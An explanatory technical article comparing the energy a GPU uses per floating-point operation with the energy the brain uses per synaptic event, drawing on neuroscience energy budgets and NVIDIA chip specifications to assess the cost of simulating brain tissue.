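# Energy per operation in GPUs and in biological synapses, and the hardware needed to simulate a brain in detail

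## Joules, floating-point operations and synaptic events

Energy per operation is the energy a device uses over some period divided by the number of elementary operations it carries out in that period. Engineers rate computer chips this way, and neuroscientists can do the same for the brain, where the obvious operation to count is the arrival of a nerve signal at a synapse, a contact point between two nerve cells. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip behind most current artificial intelligence, draws several hundred. Estimating how much electricity a computer would need to simulate a brain requires putting the two on one scale, which means deciding what units to use, what to count, and what "simulate" means.

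### Joules and watts

The joule is the unit of energy, and lifting a 100-gram apple by one metre takes about one. A watt is one joule per second, so a 20-watt brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day. The brain is about 2% of a person's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*. Single operations, in chips or in cells, use tiny fractions of a joule. A microjoule is a millionth of a joule, a nanojoule a billionth, a picojoule a trillionth, and a femtojoule a thousandth of a picojoule.

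Watts alone are not enough to compare the efficiency of two devices, because the devices can do very different amounts of work in the same second. University at Buffalo's *How can AI be more energy efficient?* (2025) compares an estimated energy use of over 6,000 joules for one text response from an AI model with the brain's 20 joules per second, but the first figure is energy per task and the second is a rate. At 20 watts, the brain uses 6,000 joules in five minutes, so a person who takes longer than that to write the same text uses more energy than the model.

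*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and GPUs use per word. People converse at a median of about 200 words per minute, which at 20 watts comes to 6 joules per word. Language models running on Nvidia's H100 and similar GPUs used distinctly less than that, based on public benchmarks converted at two tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) per word. The result depends on the GPUs answering many requests at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model from memory over all of them. It also depends on attributing all of the brain's power to talking, although the brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body. Still, it is a fair comparison of energy per word. It has little bearing on the energy needed to simulate a brain, since a language model produces words without reproducing anything that happens inside a brain. Estimating that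 energy requires a much smaller unit of work than a word.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that holds a voltage across its outer membrane and sends signals to other cells. The human brain has about 86 billion of them. Inputs push a neuron's voltage up or down, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre, the axon. The axon branches and forms synapses, often thousands, with other neurons. At most synapses, the arrival of the pulse may cause the axon's end to release a packet (a vesicle) of a chemical called a neurotransmitter. The transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, and charged atoms flow through them, slightly changing that cell's voltage.

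Pumps in the membrane, powered by the energy-carrying molecule ATP, then move the charged atoms back. Much of this pumping goes on whether or not signals arrive. Quanta reports that keeping membrane voltages stable accounts for at least half of the brain's energy use, and that demanding mental work raises consumption by only about 5% over rest. Any figure for the brain's energy per operation therefore depends on whether it includes this baseline use.

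A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not the synapse releases transmitter. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* reports that about half of arrivals at most synapses fail to trigger a release, while Quanta's account of work by the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey gives a success rate of 20%. The energy per successful release is twice the energy per event if half of arrivals succeed, and five times if 20% do. Padamsey argues that evolution has favoured information per unit of energy over total information sent.

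Human synapses may fail less often than these figures suggest. A spike typically releases either no vesicle or one at each release site, as *The meaning of spikes from the neuron's point of view* describes, but a synapse can have several sites. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* gives about 6 working sites per contact zone in human cortex, against about 1.6 in rats. If each site released a vesicle independently on one spike in five, a synapse with six sites would release at least one vesicle on about 74% of spikes, and one with 1.6 sites on about 30%. Another review, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, describes connections between excitatory cells in the upper layers of human cortex as substantially reliable.

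Counting arrivals avoids this uncertainty, and it matches what people who simulate brain tissue already count. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, reviewed a decade of work on one standard test, a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They define energy per synaptic event as

energy per event = energy used by the computer during the run / (neurons × connections per neuron × spikes per neuron per second × seconds of biological time)

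with a separate product for each population of neurons, all added together. Ten seconds of biological time in this model produces about 2.47 million spikes. Each spike goes to nearly 3,900 synapses on average, which makes about 9.6 billion events. The time in the denominator is the model's and not the computer's, so a machine that takes twice as long at the same power uses twice the energy per event. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, count in the same way: one event is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron.

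### GPUs, FLOPs and number formats

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Engineers developed it for computer graphics, and it suits neural networks because both apply the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers. Most of those numbers are stored in memory chips beside the processor, and the GPU must fetch them before using them.

A GPU's basic operation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. The computer stores each of these numbers as a string of digits plus an exponent that places the point, as in 6.02 × 10^23. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Neural networks mostly do multiply-accumulates (MACs), which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. One MAC is two FLOPs, so confusing the two units can cause a factor-of-two error.

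The number format is the count of bits (binary digits) that the computer uses for each number. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven decimal digits of precision, and a standard 16-bit one has about three. Eight bits can distinguish at most 256 values, and four bits can distinguish 16. Shorter formats save energy because the chip moves fewer bits and its multipliers need less circuitry. A multiplier for numbers half as long needs very roughly a quarter of the circuitry, since it must combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other.

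A chip's rating depends heavily on numerical precision. *Exploiting Parallelism for Fast Feynman Diagrammatics* (2025), a physics paper, gives one Nvidia GPU 0.15 trillion FLOP/s per watt at 64 bits and 8.35 trillion at 8 bits. A watt is a joule per second, so these are also trillions of FLOPs per joule, which works out to about 7 picojoules per FLOP at 64 bits and 0.12 at 8 bits. The 8-bit rating is probably a "with sparsity" figure, which counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Without them, the rating would be about half as high. Many published ratings at 8 and 4 bits also count operations on whole numbers, which are not strictly FLOPs.

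A simulated synapse may need only a few bits, though the number is an open question. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the cortical model with 16-bit synaptic strengths instead of the usual 32-bit ones and still got accurate output. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that a real synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information. Senk and colleagues describe a study that gave every synapse in a population the same average strength and found the model's correlation statistics unchanged, which suggests that this test hardly depends on individual strengths. A model that learns would need more precision because its strengths must change by small amounts. The neurons' voltages would too, because the program updates them every 0.1 milliseconds and rounding errors can build up.

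### The gap as a formula

With these units the comparison fits on one line:

gap = (joules per FLOP × FLOPs needed per synaptic event) / (joules per synaptic event in the brain)

The gap is the computer's energy per event divided by the brain's, so a gap of 1 means they use the same energy and a gap of 1,000 means the computer uses a thousand times more. Each of the three quantities is uncertain, for a different reason.

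**Joules per FLOP** depends on the number format, how busy the chip is, and what the power figure includes. A manufacturer's rating divides the chip's power by its maximum arithmetic rate. Real programs do less arithmetic, and a whole machine draws more power than its processor. Schöfmann and colleagues used 3.6 times less energy per event than an earlier system, but they note that their figure covers only the processors, while the older one includes external memory and other parts of the circuit board.

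**FLOPs needed per synaptic event** is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it depends partly on what synapses do. A simple approach, mentioned in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, is to count one FLOP for each spike through a synapse. In an ordinary neural network, the chip must multiply each incoming signal by the synapse's strength before adding the result. A spike is all or nothing, so the signal is always 0 or 1 and the chip only needs to add the strength when a spike arrives. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026), a paper on networks of spiking neurons, counts synaptic operations this way. It assigns 0.9 picojoules to an addition and 4.6 to a multiply-accumulate, following a convention for an older generation of chips.

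Real synapses release transmitter at random, change strength with recent use, and act over time, so one addition per synaptic event may be far too little. Olin-Ammentorp, who compares a synapse to a multiplication, calls the comparison "undoubtedly reductive". Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, is the main attempt to work out how much computation is enough. Popular accounts often don't state how many operations they assume per event. *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, from the US standards institute NIST, credits the brain with the equivalent of an exaflop, 10^18 operations per second, on 20 watts. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain handles 70 to 700 trillion synaptic events per second, so an exaflop would mean about 1,400 to 14,000 operations per event.

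The energy per synaptic event in the brain depends on how many events there are, and nobody has counted them. Published estimates of the average firing rate range from 0.7 spikes per second (Olin-Ammentorp) to 4 (Quanta), and Olin-Ammentorp's estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure also depends on how much of the brain's 20 watts is attributed to synaptic events.

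Estimates of a computer's energy use per synaptic event based on peak hardware ratings are far lower than measurements from simulations. Assuming one or a few FLOPs per event, peak ratings imply that the hardware uses between the same energy per event as the brain and a few thousand times more. Simulations of cortex measured with a power meter, which require no assumption about FLOPs, use roughly a hundred thousand to a million times the brain's energy per event, based on mid-range estimates of the brain's event rate.

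Much of the difference comes from data movement. To deliver one spike to one neuron, Schöfmann and colleagues' program looks up the synapse's target, strength and delay, then performs a single addition. On ordinary processors those numbers are scattered through memory, so the arithmetic units sit idle for most of the run while the data is fetched, whereas a peak rating is calculated as if they were always busy.

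### Simulation and emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom's early roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). It defines a simulation as a system that gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation does so by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the person would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

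The short web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* also sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation, separate from whether the model is accurate. The model must cover approximately all of the neurons, follow an accurate map of the actual synapses, include different cell types, run at the timescale of spikes, and use at least point neurons, which the program treats as single units with no spatial structure. The field has not settled how many neurons count as a "whole brain". The web edition requires at least 95%, and the full report requires at least 90%.

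Computational neuroscientists use the word "simulation" more loosely, for any run of a neural model on a computer, and the literature on energy per synaptic event uses it the same way. Energy per synaptic event is defined only for models with synaptic events, so it applies to the cortical model but not to the diary writer. The cortical model is still well short of the minimum for an emulation. It has point neurons and spikes, but its 77,000 neurons are about a millionth of the number in a human brain, and its wiring is drawn at random from connection statistics measured in rats and cats.

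## What a synaptic event costs the brain

The denominator of the formula is the brain's energy per synaptic event. Dividing the brain's power by the number of events per second gives between 20 femtojoules and 2 picojoules. Adding up the energy that cells use to send one spike and respond to it gives about 5 to 20 femtojoules. Both estimates can be right, because the first attributes all of the brain's energy use to synaptic events, including the energy for repairing cells and keeping idle ones ready to fire.

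### Dividing 20 watts by the event rate

The 20-watt figure comes from how fast the brain burns glucose, which is almost its only fuel. Lennie's *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003) gives a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. Burning a gram of glucose releases about 15.6 kilojoules, so the brain uses about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts.

The number of events per second is the number of synapses times the average firing rate. At Lennie's density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has about 330 trillion synapses, or 17,500 for each of its 19 billion neurons.

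Firing rates are harder to establish, because researchers record from few cells and find the busy ones more easily. Averages of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second are typical in rodents, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. Lennie instead estimated the human rate from the energy supply. Resting human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, enough to make 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute. About half of that powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions across membranes, judging by how much energy use falls when a drug blocks them. Most of the pumps' share keeps resting voltages steady. Lennie divided the remainder by the energy each spike uses and got an average of 0.16 spikes per second. When he changed several assumptions at once, so that spikes used less energy or more energy was available, he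 got 0.94.

Olin-Ammentorp's synapse counts for the whole brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The lowest count gives 10^13 synaptic events per second at 0.1 spikes per second, and the highest gives 10^15 at 1 spike per second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by these event rates gives 2 picojoules per event at the lower rate and 20 femtojoules at the higher one. A middle rate of 10^14 events per second gives 200 femtojoules.

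The true rate of synaptic events is unlikely to be much above 10^15 per second. Lennie calculates that if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Under the assumptions that give the lowest energy per spike, this limit rises to 3.1 spikes per second. With 330 trillion synapses, the two limits give about 6 × 10^14 and 10^15 events per second. The rate of 4 spikes per second that Quanta gives for the brain is therefore hard to reconcile with human energy use, at least as an average over the cortex.

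### Adding up the ATP

Cells release energy by splitting ATP, so a budget in ATP molecules can be converted into joules. One molecule yields about 20 kT, according to Karbowski (2021), in *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*. The unit kT is the typical energy of a molecule's random thermal motion, about 4.3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so one ATP yields about 8.6 × 10^-20 joules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses a lower value, 6.4 × 10^-20, and Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, rounds up to 10^-19. These differences are small compared with the other uncertainties.

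Attwell and Laughlin (2001) made the first detailed budget of this kind in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. It covers rodent grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Attwell and Laughlin followed the release of one vesicle of glutamate, the main transmitter that excites other neurons, and estimated the ATP that each step uses.

| Step | ATP molecules per vesicle |
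| --- | --- |
| Pumping out sodium that enters the receiving cell through fast channels | 67,000 |
| Pumping out sodium and calcium that enter through slower (NMDA) channels | 70,000 |
| Pumping out the calcium that triggered the release | 12,000 |
| Collecting, processing and repacking the glutamate | 11,000 |
| Chemical signalling inside the receiving cell | 3,000 |
| Fusing the vesicle with the membrane and retrieving it | under 1,000 |

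A synaptic event uses about 1.64 × 10^5 ATP in total, or 14 femtojoules, and more than four-fifths of that goes on pumping ions back out of the receiving cell. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. For connections between cortical cells, the data available in 2001 implied that between 140,000 and 1.9 million sodium ions enter through the fast channels per vesicle. Attwell and Laughlin used 200,000, relying mainly on better measurements from outside the cortex.

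A spike uses much more energy than a vesicle because it changes the voltage along the whole axon. In rodent cortex, an axon with all its branches runs for about 4 centimetres through grey matter and is about 0.3 micrometres thick. Charging that much membrane, along with the cell body and the dendrites (the branching fibres that receive inputs), takes at least 2.9 × 10^8 sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this by four to allow for inefficiency. The pump moves three sodium ions per ATP, so they arrived at 3.84 × 10^8 ATP, or 33 picojoules. That is over 2,000 times the cost of a vesicle, but thousands of synapses share it:

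energy per event = (vesicles released per arrival × energy per vesicle) + (energy per spike / synapses per neuron)

If a rodent neuron has 8,000 synapses and a quarter of them release a vesicle on each spike, the vesicles account for an average of 41,000 ATP per synapse and the spike itself for 48,000. Together they use 7.7 femtojoules per synaptic event. Later energy budgets put the spike at only about 1.2 × 10^8 ATP for the whole neuron, which lowers the total to 4.8 femtojoules.

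Lennie scaled the energy budget up to human cortex, where neurons have longer axons and dendrites and roughly twice as many synapses. He assumed that half of the synapses release a vesicle on each spike. He estimated that one spike, including its effects at all the synapses it reaches, uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP. Dividing this by 17,500 synapses gives 137,000 ATP, or 12 femtojoules, per event. Sandberg's calculation, which uses rounder numbers, gives 10 femtojoules per synaptic transmission.

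Release failures reduce the average energy used per event, since most of the ATP is used to recover from a release. Levy and Baxter (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Neuronal Computation via Quantal Synaptic Failures*, argued that this helps explain why synapses fail so often, and that the randomness is optimal for one kind of information processing. Human synapses may save less energy this way because they have about six release sites. If each site releases a vesicle for one in five arriving spikes, a spike releases 1.2 vesicles on average, which would use 17 femtojoules, excluding any share of the energy used by the spike itself.

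### Why the spike's share fell

Assuming an average of 4 spikes per second, Attwell and Laughlin estimated that grey matter uses 47% of its signalling energy on spikes, 34% on the effects of glutamate on receiving cells, 13% on maintaining resting voltages, and 3% on recycling glutamate.

The large share for spikes depended on the multiplier of four. A spike begins when sodium ions flow into the cell and ends when potassium ions flow out. If the two flows overlap, the outgoing potassium cancels part of the effect of the incoming sodium, so more sodium has to enter and later be pumped out. The multiplier came from a 1975 estimate by the physiologist Alan Hodgkin for the squid's giant axon, where the overlap is large. In 2009 Carter and Bean measured the multiplier in mammalian neurons and found it was much lower. In the main type of cortical cell, sodium entry was only 1.24 times the theoretical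 minimum.

Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, recalculated the old budget with the new multiplier. The estimated energy per spike fell by 69%, and the estimated signalling energy of the cortex fell by 32%, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. The share used by spikes fell to 21%, while the share used by receptors in the receiving cells rose to 50% and the share used to maintain resting voltages rose to 20%. The receptors' share rose because the total was smaller, not because they used more energy.

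The revised budget fits the measured total less well than the original did. Rat cortex uses 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. The gap between the budget and this total is presumably housekeeping, meaning work unrelated to signalling, such as making proteins and fats and moving materials around the cell. Estimates of housekeeping range from 25% to 50% of total energy use, which Howarth and colleagues point out would put the total for cortex at 27 to 41 micromoles. The lower figure is below the measured range, so housekeeping may well take more than a quarter of the total.

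Later budgets have mostly kept these shares. One by Harris and colleagues, cited in *The Energy Homeostasis Principle*, also assumes 4 spikes per second and assigns 22% to spikes and 50% to currents in the receiving cells. Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, divide the total, including housekeeping, into about 40% for housekeeping and resting voltages, 16% for spikes and 44% for synapses. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, suggest that the early budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes but may have underestimated the energy used to recycle vesicles.

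Some accounts give synapses a much larger share of the brain's energy. A recent review, *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, puts it at 80%. That number probably comes from Attwell and Laughlin, whose shares for spikes and for the effects of glutamate add up to 81%. But only the glutamate share is energy used at synapses, and their percentages exclude the energy cells use for housekeeping.

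### Where the rest of the power goes

Lennie estimates that the neocortex uses 44% of the brain's glucose, or 8.8 of its 20 watts. The other 11 watts goes to the cerebellum at the back of the brain, to deep brain structures, and to white matter, the bundles of long axons that connect distant regions. White matter has very few synapses, yet Tonielli and colleagues put its ATP use at 1.85 watts, compared with 3.09 watts for the grey matter of the cortex. Much of the cerebellum's energy also has little to do with synaptic events. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with about four inputs each, and Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining resting voltages takes 54% of the cerebellum's signalling energy.

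At 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, the neocortex has about 5.3 × 10^13 synaptic events per second. It uses 8.8 watts, or 165 femtojoules per event. Nearly half of that power is lost as heat when cells turn glucose into ATP, which leaves about 4.9 watts usable. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* gives a similar figure of 4.4 watts of ATP for the human cortex, and 9.6 watts for the whole brain.

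Housekeeping uses about half of the cortex's ATP. Maintaining resting voltages uses another 38%, with 28 points for neurons and 10 for glia, the cells that support neurons and clear away used transmitter. The remaining 13%, or 0.64 watts, powers spikes and their effects. Dividing that by the number of synaptic events gives 12 femtojoules per event, the same as the figure from adding up ATP.

The match is not independent confirmation, because Lennie chose the firing rate that would use up the remaining energy. If human neurons fire more often than 0.16 times per second, then either spikes or the brain's fixed processes must use less energy than he thought. Lowering the energy per spike doesn't change the rate much by itself, since repeating his calculation with the multiplier of 1.24 gives about 0.22 spikes per second. As a partial check, Lennie noted that glucose use in the visual cortex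 rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a flickering pattern. If the neurons were silent in the dark, that increase would supply enough energy for an average of 0.8 spikes per second, so even a strongly driven region probably fires at a modest rate.

*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (Karbowski, 2012) divides measured glucose use by the measured density of synapses, so its estimate doesn't depend on firing rates. It gives 160,000 to 280,000 ATP per synapse per second in primate cortex, and Lennie's numbers give 170,000. Each synapse therefore uses about as much energy per second as releasing one or two vesicles takes, whether or not any spikes arrive. This is 14 to 24 femtojoules per event at 1 spike per second, and 86 to 150 femtojoules at 0.16 spikes per second.

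Fixed energy use adds less to each synaptic event when neurons fire more often. A neuron in rodent cortex uses about 2.2 × 10^9 ATP per second on signalling, including maintaining its resting voltage, according to *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*. At 4 spikes per second and 8,000 synapses, that is 6 femtojoules per event. The same items in Lennie's human energy budget come to 46 femtojoules per event, largely because the human neuron spreads its resting energy use over 1/25 as many spikes.

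Synapses may account for part of the energy the brain uses at rest. BioTechniques' *Package not delivered* reports that the brains of people in comas still use glucose at about half the normal rate, although their neurons signal very little. Researchers at Weill Cornell Medicine traced some of this resting consumption to synaptic vesicles. Protons steadily leak out of the vesicles, and pumps in the vesicle membranes use ATP to push the protons back in.

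### Computation and communication

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, divided the cortex's ATP use by purpose instead of by cellular process. They define computation as a neuron combining its inputs to determine when it will next fire. In their model, the neuron estimates a hidden quantity in its inputs, and its output is the time between one spike and the next. Communication is moving signals from one place to another without changing their content, which includes sending spikes along axons. They estimate that computation in the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts of ATP and communication about 3.5 watts.

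The numbers are sensitive to the inputs. The preprint of the same work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. The split also looks very different from the one that Howarth and colleagues give for rodents, in which receptors in the receiving cells use half the signalling energy. Most people would count the currents through those receptors as part of how a neuron combines its inputs, yet Levy and Calvert attribute less than 3% of their total to computation.

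In *Brain power* (2021), a commentary on the paper, Balasubramanian compares its energy budget with Lennie's. The two roughly agree on the total power of grey matter, but Lennie attributes half of it to processes that don't depend on electrical activity. Balasubramanian puts the disagreement down partly to different data on the number of synapses and how often transmission succeeds.

A synaptic event involves both communication and computation, because a spike has to travel to the synapse before the receiving cell can respond. A GPU also uses energy to move data, which a rating for its arithmetic alone mostly leaves out. Comparing such a rating with all of the brain's power favours the GPU, and comparing a whole computer with the 0.1 watts the brain uses for computation favours the brain. Even the 0.1 watts is far above the physical minimum, since Levy and Calvert put a neuron's energy per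 bit at about 10^8 times the theoretical best.

### Which joules to count

The table divides several power figures by the same rate of synaptic events, Lennie's estimate of 5.3 × 10^13 per second for the neocortex, so the energies per event differ only because the power figures do.

| Energy counted | Power (watts) | Energy per event (femtojoules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose, whole brain | 20 | 380 |
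| Glucose, neocortex | 8.8 | 165 |
| All ATP, neocortex | 4.9 | 92 |
| ATP for ion pumps, neocortex | 2.4 | 46 |
| ATP for spikes and their effects, neocortex | 0.64 | 12 |
| ATP for computation (Levy and Calvert) | 0.1 | 2 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 200. The first is too high because it divides the whole brain's power among events in the neocortex alone. Uncertainty about the event rate also affects the rows differently. If the true rate were twice as high, the first three figures would halve, because the total power measured by scans would stay the same. The figure for spikes and their effects could stay near 12 femtojoules, since each extra event uses extra ATP, but they would then use about 1.3 watts and leave less for resting voltages and housekeeping. At ten times the rate, 12 femtojoules per event would add up to 6.4 watts, more than all the neocortex's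 ATP provides, so each event would have to use less than about 9 femtojoules.

One could reasonably leave out housekeeping, because a computer simulating a brain doesn't need to build proteins, and its power figure doesn't include the energy used to manufacture or repair it. But a brain can't process anything without its resting voltages, and a simulation similarly uses energy even when no spikes arrive, because the program keeps updating every neuron's voltage. A computer's measured power also includes the energy that its power supply and memory lose as heat, much as the brain's 20 watts includes the heat lost in making ATP.

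A whole computer running a simulation is most comparable to the whole brain, which uses 20 watts, or 200 femtojoules per event at 10^14 events per second. The 12-femtojoule figure is closer to the energy used by one additional event in a brain that is already running. Using 12 instead of 200 makes the ratio of any computer's energy per event to the brain's about 17 times larger.

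## What a floating-point operation costs a GPU

A chip's energy per FLOP at peak speed is its rated power divided by the most FLOPs it can do in a second. NVIDIA lists a maximum power of 700 watts for the H100 and a 16-bit rate of 990 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity, which works out to 0.71 picojoules per FLOP. With sparsity, the listed rate doubles to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which would be 0.35 picojoules per FLOP. At 32 bits the H100 does 67 trillion FLOP/s, which works out to about 10 picojoules per FLOP.

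The higher rate requires two of every four numbers in a matrix to be zero. Programmers mostly ignored the feature because forcing half of a model's numbers to zero made the model less accurate, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The dense ratings are therefore better for comparison.

### Peak ratings of recent chips

The table gives picojoules per FLOP for the H100 and the three NVIDIA generations since. The rates come from the NVIDIA data sheet for Blackwell, the NVIDIA technical article on Blackwell Ultra (2025), and the NVIDIA product page for Rubin (2026). The cloud company Verda lists Blackwell Ultra's 16-bit and 32-bit rates.

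| Number format | H100 (700 W) | Blackwell (1,200 W) | Blackwell Ultra (1,400 W) | Rubin (2,300 W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit, dense | 10 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| 16-bit, dense | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 8-bit, dense | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 4-bit, dense | – | 0.12 | 0.093 | 0.066 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 | – |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | – | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.046 |

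The Rubin column is the least certain. NVIDIA does not disclose the chip's power, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Chu and colleagues put it at up to 2,300 watts, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives the same figure, up from 1,800. Unlike earlier chips, Rubin handles sparsity by removing whatever zeros the data already contains. NVIDIA lists 35 quadrillion FLOP/s for dense 4-bit work and 50 quadrillion for work with enough zeros, but Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the 50 quadrillion figure. HWCooling gives a dense rate of 25 quadrillion, apparently by halving the 50, which would have been right for earlier chips.

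A GPU's peak rate can be calculated without running a program. Rubin has 224 processing blocks, each of which can do 32,768 multiply-accumulates on 4-bit numbers per clock cycle, and it runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these together, and counting each multiply-accumulate as two FLOPs, gives 35 quadrillion FLOPs per second. The rating therefore assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy on every cycle.

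Between the H100 and Rubin, the energy per FLOP at 8 bits fell by a factor of 2.7. At 16 bits it fell by only a fifth, and Rubin uses slightly more than Blackwell. At 32 bits it rose. NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units only for the 4-bit and 8-bit formats, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a bet that most AI work will move to them. The type of 8-bit number also matters, since Blackwell Ultra does 5 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit floating-point numbers but, by Verda's figures, only 0.165 quadrillion on 8-bit integers.

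Going from 32 to 16 bits cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 15 to 31, but simpler multiplier circuitry would explain only a roughly fourfold saving. Most of the rest comes from using different hardware. The 32-bit row describes the GPU's general-purpose units, while the other rows describe Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Rubin can also do 32-bit matrix arithmetic on its Tensor Cores by splitting each calculation into several less precise ones. NVIDIA rates this at 400 trillion FLOP/s, against 130 trillion for the general-purpose units, so the energy per operation falls from 18 picojoules to 6 at the same precision.

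This matters for comparisons with the brain, whose mid-range figure is 0.2 picojoules per synaptic event. Rubin's Tensor Cores use less than that for one 8-bit FLOP, but its general-purpose units use about 90 times the brain's figure for one 32-bit FLOP. A program that adds up synaptic inputs one at a time can use only the general-purpose units. The 32-bit figures may be somewhat too high, because a chip doing only 32-bit work may not draw its full rated power.

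### Where the energy goes

**Arithmetic** uses a small share of a GPU's power. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) lists energies for chips made with a 7-nanometre process, one or two generations behind the H100's. A 32-bit multiplication uses 1.31 picojoules and a 32-bit addition 0.38. At 16 bits the figures are 0.21 and 0.11, so a multiply-accumulate uses 0.32 picojoules, or 0.16 per FLOP. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives about 0.15. At 0.16 picojoules per FLOP, an H100 doing 990 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second would use about 160 of its 700 watts for arithmetic. At 32 bits it would use about 57 watts, or 8%. The true shares are probably lower because the H100's transistors are newer.

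Adding two 8-bit integers uses the least energy of any operation in the list, 7 femtojoules. One additional synaptic event uses 12 femtojoules in Lennie's budget for human cortex, so a GPU that used energy only for these additions could already match the brain's energy use per operation.

**Registers and caches** are memories on the chip itself. To add two numbers, a general-purpose unit has to read them from registers, tiny memories beside the arithmetic units, and then write the result back. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), drawing on older studies, ranks registers as the largest component of the power used by activity inside the chip. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) also attributes most of a processor's energy to moving data through caches, registers and wires. Reading a 32-bit number from an 8-kilobyte on-chip memory uses about 3.8 picojoules, three times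 the energy of multiplying it. Tensor Cores save energy partly because each number they read is used in many multiplications.

Wires use energy in proportion to their length. Sending one bit across a whole chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. Sending a 32-bit number that far takes about 19 picojoules, as much as 15 multiplications.

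**Off-chip memory** in data-centre GPUs is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI processor, gives 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, the type used in Blackwell. Part of that energy opens a row of memory cells, and part moves the bit across a memory chip (0.2 picojoules per millimetre) and down through the stack (about 0.15 picojoules per layer). The paper estimates that a version with much less capacity would use 1.45 picojoules per bit. The 7-nanometre list works out to 5.5 picojoules per bit for the older HBM2.

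Measurements suggest that 3.44 picojoules per bit is too low. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) reports that the memory on three H200 GPUs drew up to 248 watts on average, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt limit. The H200's memory can deliver at most 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it used at least 6.5 picojoules per bit delivered. Memory also uses energy to retain data that isn't being read, which a figure per bit moved may leave out.

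**Links between chips** use 1 to 10 picojoules per bit, according to the 2023 estimates. Each Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 trillion bytes per second with other GPUs, so its links would use between 14 and 144 watts at full speed.

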